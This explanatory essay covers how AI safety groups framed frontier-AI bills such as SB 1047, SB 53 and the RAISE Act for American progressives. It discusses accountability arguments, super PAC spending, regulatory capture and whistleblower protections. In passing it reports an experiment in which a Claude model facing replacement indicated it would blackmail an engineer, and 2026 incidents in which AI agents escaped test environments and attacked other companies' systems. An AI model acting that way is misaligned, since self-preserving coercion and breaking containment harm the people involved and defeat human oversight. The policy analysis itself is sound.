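# How AI safety groups pitched catastrophic-risk rules to American progressives

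## What did AI safety groups want, and why were progressives hard to win over?

AI safety groups are organisations founded or funded mainly out of concern that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. From 2024 to 2026 they asked American legislators for rules on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Congress had mostly given up on acting before that year's elections. Much of the work therefore took place in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature, so the groups needed progressives, meaning the left of the Democratic Party and the unions, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations around it. The groups started at a disadvantage because, in 2023, some of the technology industry's best-known critics had told the public that talk of AI wiping out humanity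 was a distraction.

The dispute was partly about the difference between catastrophic and existential risk, which newspapers often treat as the same thing. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from an AI system, either because someone misuses it or because its developer loses control of it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people in the AI safety movement worry about both, but the bills they backed define only catastrophes.

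The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the dangers to legislators in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of a state bill. They included chatbots that help an amateur make a biological weapon, automated cyberattacks on power grids, and models that evade human oversight. Much of the committee's evidence about models evading oversight came from experiments. In one, researchers told a Claude model that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The committee added that experts disagreed considerably about deceptive or rogue AI, partly because there was still little evidence, though the amount was growing.

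### What the rules ask of developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful and expensive AI models. Three bills to regulate such companies recur throughout this history:

- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a narrower successor that relies on disclosure.
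- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

SB 53 is the clearest example of how such a law works. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its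 risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, the law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They decide what to write, and they don't have to meet a particular safety standard. But once a large developer publishes its framework, it has to follow it. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company that drops a promise it used to make voluntarily now risks a lawsuit.

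SB 1047 would have gone much further. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) described the core of the bill, as it stood that August, as a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophic harm, plus an ability to shut the model down in an emergency. Developers would also have needed annual audits. The New York law is closer to SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident, at 72 hours. Its final version leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

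The thresholds in the California bills are high but far short of human extinction. SB 1047 targeted mass-casualty events or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must come from a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

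### The groups and their partners

Five organisations appear most often. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth movement for what it called "safe and equitable AI". The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale dangers from AI and other technologies and is best known for its open letters. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. ControlAI, which started in Britain, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

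Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice organisation, worked alongside some of these groups but was not one of them. It came to AI through its interest in incomes and corporate power, and it co-sponsored both California bills. (In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that champions it, and its author is the legislator who carries it, in both cases State Senator Scott Wiener.) Its director, Teri Olle, told Lovely that the real question in SB 1047 was who decides the safety standards for such a powerful technology. People can care about that question without having any view on whether AI might kill everyone.

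### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Some of the letter's questions concerned propaganda and lost jobs, but the one that drew the most criticism was whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

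The first work cited in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four belong to the field known as AI ethics, which studies how AI systems already harm people through bias, exploitative labour and concentrated corporate power. They did not welcome the citation, and within days they published a joint reply through Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They accepted some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but rejected nearly everything else in it.

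They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, and called it dangerous. They also thought that talk of "digital minds" let companies avoid responsibility: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They said the conversation had left out gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, immigrants facing automated border controls, and people traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

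Mitchell told Reuters more bluntly that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The charge that the letter addressed none of the present harms was a little harsh. Its signatories had asked for liability for AI-caused harm and for institutions to cope with economic disruption. But they wrote about what machines might do to "us" or to "civilization", and did not mention the people described in the ethics researchers' reply.

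Two months later the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others were people a progressive might trust, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the liberal legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, but only in the fourth paragraph, under a headline about extinction and nuclear war.

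Some in the safety movement tried to close the gap in October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address current and future harms together. By then the two positions had hardened into "safety" and "ethics" camps, and progressives who followed the subject had probably first heard about the safety camp from its critics.

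### Reasons for distrust

The company executives' involvement brought the extinction statement news coverage but also made people suspicious of it. A chief executive who says his product might destroy the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and it helps him if investors and customers believe that. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also included a question about whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A related suspicion was regulatory capture, the worry that large companies wanted rules that they could afford but smaller rivals could not. Goldman recalled that many people doubted the motives of OpenAI's Sam Altman when he asked Congress for regulation in May 2023.

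The industry's response to SB 1047 counts against the capture theory, at least for that bill. No major AI company supported it when Lovely wrote about it in August 2024, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Companies that wanted the regulation for their own benefit would hardly have opposed it. Their opposition is weaker evidence against the hype theory, since a company can advertise how dangerously powerful its models are and still object to the legal duties that follow. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 also gives some grounds for suspicion, because the company told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed.

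The second grievance was about attention, and activists probably felt it most. If legislators, reporters and donors spend their time on a danger that may never arrive, people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job or a loan wait longer for help. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, described the existential-risk story as a play to "take all the air out of the room". When critics of SB 1047 said they would rather see laws against deepfake pornography, Wiener told Goldman that other bills before the same legislature dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". So the legislature could consider both subjects at once. It is harder to judge whether a big fight over frontier models uses up the political capital that other AI bills need, and a list of pending bills does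 not settle that.

The groups' funding was another obstacle. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, Reuters reported, and the Center for AI Safety had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by a Facebook fortune and closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. To people who had spent years fighting Silicon Valley, this looked like one set of technology millionaires arguing with another. The DAIR reply went further and tied the Future of Life Institute to a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. The source of a group's money affects whether a union or a tenants' group will want to ally with it, though it isn't evidence about whether a risk is real.

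By 2024 opponents of regulation had picked up the same complaints. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which opposed SB 1047, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". But Wiener, Olle and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, who were trying to pass the bill, all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction.

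### One duty, two frames

A frame is a choice of what an issue is about: who is harmed, who is to blame and what should be done. Reframing means arguing for the same or a similar policy on different grounds to suit an audience. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a person can believe both arguments.

The 2023 dispute was mostly about who was in danger and who or what was to blame. The pause letter's signatories warned that AI systems nobody could control might endanger humanity, while the ethics researchers were concerned about the danger companies posed to particular workers, artists and migrants. The two sides were closer on remedies than their tone suggested, because both wanted outside scrutiny of AI developers and wanted those developers to answer for harm. Because of that overlap, the safety groups could change their argument while keeping much of their policy.

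One duty in SB 53 can be used to support either argument. Large frontier developers use their newest models inside the company, sometimes long before the public sees them. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months.

The argument from catastrophe is that a capable model may learn to deceive its developers and get around their controls, possibly before release. Anyone within reach of the damage could be a victim, the immediate cause is a system its developers misjudged, and the remedy is to warn the state early. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the duty in roughly this way, quoting a panel of experts that Newsom had convened after his veto.

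The same panel supplied material for a second argument by comparing AI developers with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. In this argument, the victims are members of the public from whom a company has withheld information, the culprits are executives, and the remedy is to make them share that information. The committee used the tobacco comparison to defend the reports that companies must publish, but the panel had been writing about companies' "internal risk assessments", so the argument applies equally well to the internal summaries.

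SB 53 does not fit progressives' concerns perfectly. The summaries that go to emergency officials are confidential and exempt from California's public records act. That may satisfy someone who fears a rogue model, but someone drawn to the bill by the comparison with tobacco companies will want to know why the public can't read them. The ethics researchers had also asked in 2023 for developers to disclose their training data and model architecture, and SB 53 requires neither.

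## How were safety rules presented as holding Big Tech accountable?

The tobacco comparison belongs to a larger argument that a few very rich companies are putting the public at risk to make money, and that the government should stop them. Progressives already knew this argument from years of campaigning against Facebook and Google. People can agree with it without having a view on superintelligence, so it suited campaigners who wanted people uninterested in extinction risk to support frontier safety bills, meaning bills that put safety, testing or disclosure duties on frontier developers.

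### From rogue machine to faulty product

AI safety groups that argued for holding Big Tech accountable blamed managers who release a system before it is ready because delay costs money and their rivals won't wait. The pause letter of 2023 had instead described the threat as a new kind of mind.

When the developer is blamed for the danger, a model that helps a stranger build a weapon is treated as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, and its manufacturer should have found the fault before selling it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, and many people called the agents "rogue". TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* quoted Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable, who thought the word distracted regulators from "enforcing strict legal liability for flawed software deployments". Strict liability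 makes a manufacturer pay for the damage its product does even if nobody can prove that it was careless. In the same article, Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York, complained that people speak of AI as if only its developers could regulate it, which he called an attempt to "escape any kind of accountability".

If a model is a product, the obvious remedy is the oversight that other dangerous industries already face, with tests before sale, outside inspectors and penalties. Conservatives can accept this remedy as easily as progressives can. In May 2026 a coalition led by Humans First wrote to President Trump, asking him to order safety tests for frontier models before their release. The signatories compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, and said that companies couldn't be trusted to police themselves, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government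 oversight of frontier AI models*. They included Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The progressive version of the argument differs mainly in how much it blames profit.

Some people who argue this way still expect a catastrophe. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, criticised what he calls the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) repeated his prediction from two years earlier that disaster was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment, where a system doesn't do what its makers intended, than from "sci-fi-style malignant agency". He thought stories about evil machines frightened people without pointing to any realistic policy. But he thought it plausible that AI agents would hack their way out of containment,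 and noted that they had begun to do so.

Leaving out malice barely weakens the safety case, since most researchers who worry about losing control of AI worry about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The case suffers more when superintelligence is left out, because people who fear it think even a careful developer might lose control, given that nobody yet knows how to control something much cleverer than its makers. They don't believe a laboratory run by a university or a government would be safe either, though it ought to be if greed were the whole problem.

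The comparison with faulty products also fits some of the proposed duties badly. Product law mostly concerns goods already sold and compensates victims after the injury, but SB 53's confidential reports cover models that no customer has used yet. No company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the damage warranted.

Campaigners had a good reason to keep superintelligence out of the argument, because many critics of the industry thought it competed with corporate accountability for attention. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, argued that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny puts it ahead of democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. A Guardian article, quoted at length in Spritzler's *The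 Ruling Class Wants to Lead Our Anti-AI Movement*, urged political organisers to build "populist resistance to corporate concentration of wealth and power" and dismissed "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence".

In a September post, the journalist David Sirota (2026) wrote that the "real" existential risk was corruption, because politicians in the pay of the industry would block the simple measures that could stop AI "from getting out of control in the future". He pointed out that liability laws had limited the risks of new technologies before.

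### What Accountable Tech told Californians

Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies but is not an AI safety group, used the argument throughout the fight over SB 1047. When the California Assembly passed the bill in August 2024, the group's executive director, Nicole Gill, welcomed it in *Statement on Advancement of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). She said people were using AI products to make deceptive deepfakes, impersonate political candidates and spread disinformation, while the companies made "empty pledges" to protect elections. She said the bill would "finally force Big Tech developers to prioritize our safety over their race for profits".

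SB 1047 was about catastrophes and would have done very little about deepfakes. Gill's examples make more sense as evidence that companies that break a voluntary promise about elections may also break one about biological weapons. That inference is fair, and it supports the bill's central idea of turning promises into legal duties. But a reader who knew nothing else about SB 1047 could easily have thought it would curb election disinformation.

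After Newsom vetoed the bill, Gill called his decision a "massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). She said Americans were the "unconsenting guinea pigs" of an untested industry. She named threats to democracy, civil rights and the environment, and mentioned an "unknown potential for other catastrophic harms" last, although catastrophe was the reason for the bill. But the two safeguards her group singled out for praise, testing before release and third-party audits, came from the AI safety argument for the bill.

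Calling the veto a giveaway implies something about Newsom's motives, and Gill said outright that he had "caved to industry pressure". Newsom said that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, rejected this explanation and pointed to the investor Ron Conway, who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This evidence is circumstantial and comes partly from anonymous supporters of the bill, and it doesn't prove that Newsom was repaying a favour. Two years later, *How Democrats Helped Unleash The AI Tech Bros* (Ali, 2026) still cited the veto as a case of a Democrat using his power to protect AI companies.

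Accountable Tech's campaign was small for a state of almost 40 million people, and it looks like the work of committed activists. It collected about 7,300 signatures on a worldwide petition, and in the days before the veto it directed some 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to the governor's office.

In 2025 a coalition letter urging Newsom to sign SB 53 compared AI to social media, an industry that had grown up largely unregulated. Legislators who regretted waiting so long to act on Facebook could treat the bill as a chance to act early. The comparison also suits a bill that mostly makes companies disclose what they know. It is less useful for thinking about catastrophe, because social media did its damage gradually and legislators could still respond once parents and researchers had noticed. An engineered pandemic might not allow a late response. That is a stronger reason to act early than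 social media provides, but Facebook's history is no guide to how likely such a pandemic is.

### An opponent with a budget

Until 2025 "Big Tech" was a fairly vague opponent made up of lobbyists, trade associations and a few outspoken investors. That August a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry.

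The Leading the Future network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The newsletter drew on The Intercept's analysis of election filings and on other reporting. The main committee's own filing showed $50.3 million. The network also includes one affiliate for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

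OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied Newsom over SB 1047. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the total had passed $140 million by October 2026, and that Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation under pressure from technology workers.

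The group wanted a single national approach to AI regulation and promised to support candidates of either party who agreed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted to protect consumers without giving in to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Its advertisements seldom dwelt on the national approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group planned to talk about subjects like immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI. So the industry's campaigners were also choosing arguments to suit their audience.

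Leading the Future was very useful to campaigners making the accountability argument. They could name the billionaires paying to defeat politicians who supported regulation, and no longer had to persuade people that a future model might escape its developer's control. The first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had championed the RAISE Act and was running for Congress (he lost his primary in June 2026).

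Leading the Future gives a misleading picture of the whole industry, though. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and other companies made different choices. Meta had its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, pledged $20 million to an opposing super PAC, Public First, which AI safety advocates had started to help candidates who wanted stricter oversight.

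### Guardrails Alliance

On 18 June 2026, two progressive organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). The money came from technology employees, parents and labour unions, which had their own worries about jobs. Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI* repeated a description of the PAC as a populist movement funded by small donations from people inside the AI boom.

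Technology workers gave the group a good answer to the complaint that critics of AI don't understand it. They also helped to separate the companies from their employees, which matters to an argument that blames executives and investors. Thomas herself explained the launch in terms of political power. Blavity quoted her as saying that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector".

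The Guardrails team made this case in full that summer in an op-ed for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, days after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. They began with the new model that "went rogue", then turned almost immediately to Sam Altman's meetings with politicians in Washington. The rest of the piece is about money. OpenAI had spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic $3.53 million, both large increases, and the team warned Democrats against letting "a handful of billionaires write the rules". They treated the cyberattack as proof that somebody should be in charge of these companies, but did not discuss why the agents had attacked or which safety measure would have stopped them.

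On 7 October, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two were Republicans, in Montana and Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whose opponent was a democratic socialist. Curi said the advertisements targeted candidates backed by the industry's political committees. Choosing targets by who supports them is easier than choosing them by which safety duties they would vote for, and it can lead to different targets.

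The same day, an organisation called Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Leading the Future had set out to make legislators afraid of supporting regulation, and its opponents were now using the same tactic to win support for it.

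The side that wanted regulation was much better funded than the story of workers against billionaires suggests. At the launch, Constantin compared Guardrails' $5 million with more than $100 million for Leading the Future. But by October, Guardrails and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million, and AI safety groups as a whole had spent $48 million on the elections, according to Axios figures in The Dossier's *The 'Trust and Safety' Regime Wants Its Power Back*. The Dossier, which is hostile to Guardrails, also pointed out that Hunt-Hendrix is an heiress to an oil fortune, though the donations from technology workers were still real.

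After the elections, Guardrails sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo suggesting messages about AI and the data centres that run it. One was that "AI oligarchs" and their political allies were out of step with most of the public. Holzman interviewed Thomas about the memo in *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*.

### Does a serious safety law always cost the companies money?

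By late 2026 progressives were also trying to persuade AI safety people to adopt their argument. On 14 November a senior adviser to Guardrails, who had managed Mamdani's general election campaign, posted an essay titled *I was Zohran's campaign manager* on LessWrong, a forum where people in the safety movement have discussed existential risk for years. The adviser told them that their cause was "fundamentally the same type of fight against corporate power" that unions and the populist left had always led (themayadecline, 2026).

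She argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are both endangering humanity to make enormous profits. In her view, any law that meaningfully reduced existential risk, such as a pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, would also meaningfully reduce those profits. She therefore thinks that neither company will be an ally once strong measures are under discussion, and that safety campaigners should look for partners among people who have fought corporations. She doesn't ask her readers to stop worrying about extinction, but she extends the argument to laws on other subjects, including chatbots in schools and AI systems that deny people health benefits. She thinks those harms weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe, and that laws against them would also reduce the companies' income.

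The argument depends mostly on the claim that lowering risk would also lower profits. This seems true of the measures she names, since a company that can't train its next model can't sell it. But even a pause might not hurt the companies it covered. Each laboratory spends huge sums on new models partly because its rivals do. If a law stopped all of them at once, they could save that money and keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could overtake them with a better one. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably be unhappy, though, and a pause that didn't cover foreign competitors would be expensive, so the effect on profits would depend on the details of the law.

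Some cheaper measures reduce risk and also benefit the company. Better protection for model weights, for example, makes it harder for a criminal or a hostile government to steal a dangerous model, and it protects some of the company's most valuable property. Themayadecline could reply that such a measure doesn't reduce existential risk "meaningfully". But if that word means "enough to hurt profits", her claim is true by definition, and campaigners can't use it to predict which laws the companies will oppose.

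The reverse argument, that a law must reduce catastrophic risk because it hurts AI companies, is even weaker. Keeping chatbots out of primary schools might be good for children and bad for OpenAI's sales, but it has little connection to human extinction. A movement that judged laws by how much they cost AI companies could spend years winning fights that barely change the danger from frontier models.

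Her prediction about allies has more support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it only after legislators had changed it. Anthropic also supported SB 53, but it said the bill formalised things it was already doing. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First is evidence against her prediction. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also called for more government oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*.

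An executive risks little by making a general call for oversight until there is a bill to vote on. The $20 million is harder to dismiss, because it pays for candidates who might one day vote for a law that Anthropic dislikes. Themayadecline suspects that Anthropic's good reputation is a "hollow branding exercise" and calls a bill that the company circulated in 2026 "milquetoast". She may be right about the bill, but a company can be an unreliable ally on the strictest laws and still be useful on others. A campaigner who refuses its help in advance can't use its money or its disagreement with the rest of the industry.

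### The charge that the rules help the big laboratories

Many opponents of frontier safety bills claim the opposite, that the large companies want regulation. Testing, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a rule that is a nuisance to Google might put a start-up out of business. On this view, safety campaigners can be sincere and still help the large companies. Matthew Petti made this charge against the whole movement in the libertarian magazine Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), arguing that fear of superintelligence was making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

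The usual reply is that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten said their opposition proved the theory "exactly wrong". It also thought the opposition had helped the safety movement somewhat on the left, because socialists who had suspected the movement of advertising for the AI companies had now seen it oppose them. The blog quoted the socialist magazine Jacobin, which described the fight as "capitalism versus humanity".

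"Exactly wrong" is a little strong. The companies' opposition shows that they expected this bill to hurt them more than it helped them, but they might well welcome a different one. The industry was also divided, since xAI supported the bill and Anthropic later came to favor it.

The design of the bills is better evidence against capture. SB 53's revenue threshold spares start-ups its heavier duties, so the law does little to protect Google from them. The remaining worry is that companies just below the threshold would take on new costs as they became serious competitors. Those costs would be modest for a business of that size under a disclosure law like SB 53. They would matter more under a licensing system in which a regulator had to approve each new model, because a large company with a long record and former officials on staff would probably win approval more easily.

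In October 2026 thezvi gave a different reply in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He argued that if AI companies were promoting fear of extinction to win favourable rules, they wouldn't discourage their employees from talking about it, and worried employees wouldn't feel they had to resign before speaking. This counts against a coordinated marketing campaign, but a chief executive could still like to discuss the danger in his own words and prefer that his staff didn't.

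Safety groups also make the accusation of capture. Leicht's *the flood* described a draft federal law in July 2026 that offered real gains in safety in exchange for preemption, which would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft as industry capture. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that, according to Leicht, ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. In September, that group and others sent the Senate a joint letter that raised both "plausibly existential risks" and the untrustworthiness of technology companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

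Regulatory capture is more likely to come through federal preemption than through a strict state law. Leading the Future's donors have funded a campaign for a single national standard, which could be much weaker than the state laws it replaced. But Leicht thought the draft would have made people safer. Calling it capture doesn't settle whether those gains were worth losing the state laws it would have overridden.

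## Why did whistleblower protection and worker rights enter the pitch?

Campaigners who blamed executives for the danger had to explain how anyone outside a company would learn that something was wrong. They looked to the company's own staff, since an engineer who has seen a worrying test result can tell the authorities if her employer can't retaliate against her. This argument put a whistleblower clause into both California bills. The campaigners also wanted help from unions, whose members had begun to worry about software that watched them, managed them or did their jobs. Appealing to those worries brought some large unions into the coalition but hardly changed what the bills required.

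### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. After the article appeared, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

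Around the same time, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concern about the company's safety practices, and that OpenAI responded by forming a safety committee that included many of its own board members.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

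They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees could share this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question were not yet illegal.

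The signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate open criticism. Their last and most far-reaching request was that employees be free to disclose confidential information about risks to the public if no adequate anonymous process existed.

The letter suited a progressive audience better than the previous year's extinction statement, and people on either side of the 2023 quarrel could have signed it. It listed the entrenchment of existing inequalities as the first risk, followed by manipulation and misinformation, and put human extinction last.

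CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University research centre, criticised the former employees for writing about an agreement they had signed instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. This is a little unfair, since people who fear losing their savings for speaking need to settle that problem first. But the employees' letter did not disclose a specific danger at any company, and readers would have learned very little from it about what the employees had seen.

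Two of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, later supported SB 1047. Lovely quoted Kokotajlo's prediction that the bill would not stifle AI progress as its critics said. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in favour of the bill. They said the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Leike and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI both signed. Whatever anyone thought about protecting these employees, they were useful to the campaign as expert witnesses because opponents could hardly say that they didn't understand the technology.

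### Who may report what, and to whom

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have let employees report a developer's noncompliance to California's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. For example, an employee could have reported that the company had skipped a safety test.

SB 53's whistleblower clause, now part of California's Labor Code, also protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that neither chamber of Congress has passed, would protect more people and more kinds of report.

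| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can report lawbreaking under California's general whistleblower law. | Current and former employees and independent contractors, at any company that develops or uses AI |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
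| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for such problems | The Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit for damages, court orders against the employer, and attorney's fees | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit if it takes more than 180 days; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

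SB 53 originally covered contractors, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. As the committee pointed out, this left out auditors and "red-teamers", outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They are among the people most likely to discover a dangerous ability. The federal bill would cover them and former employees, whom SB 53's clause doesn't mention, even though eight of the thirteen signers of the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies.

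Even among a frontier developer's employees, it isn't clear who qualifies for protection. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the research group Institute for Law & AI, notes that the employees responsible for such risks might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide, so an employee who wants to report a danger must first guess whether the law protects her. An article in Tech Policy Press also criticized the narrow definition and said the law lacked a proper time limit for bringing a case.

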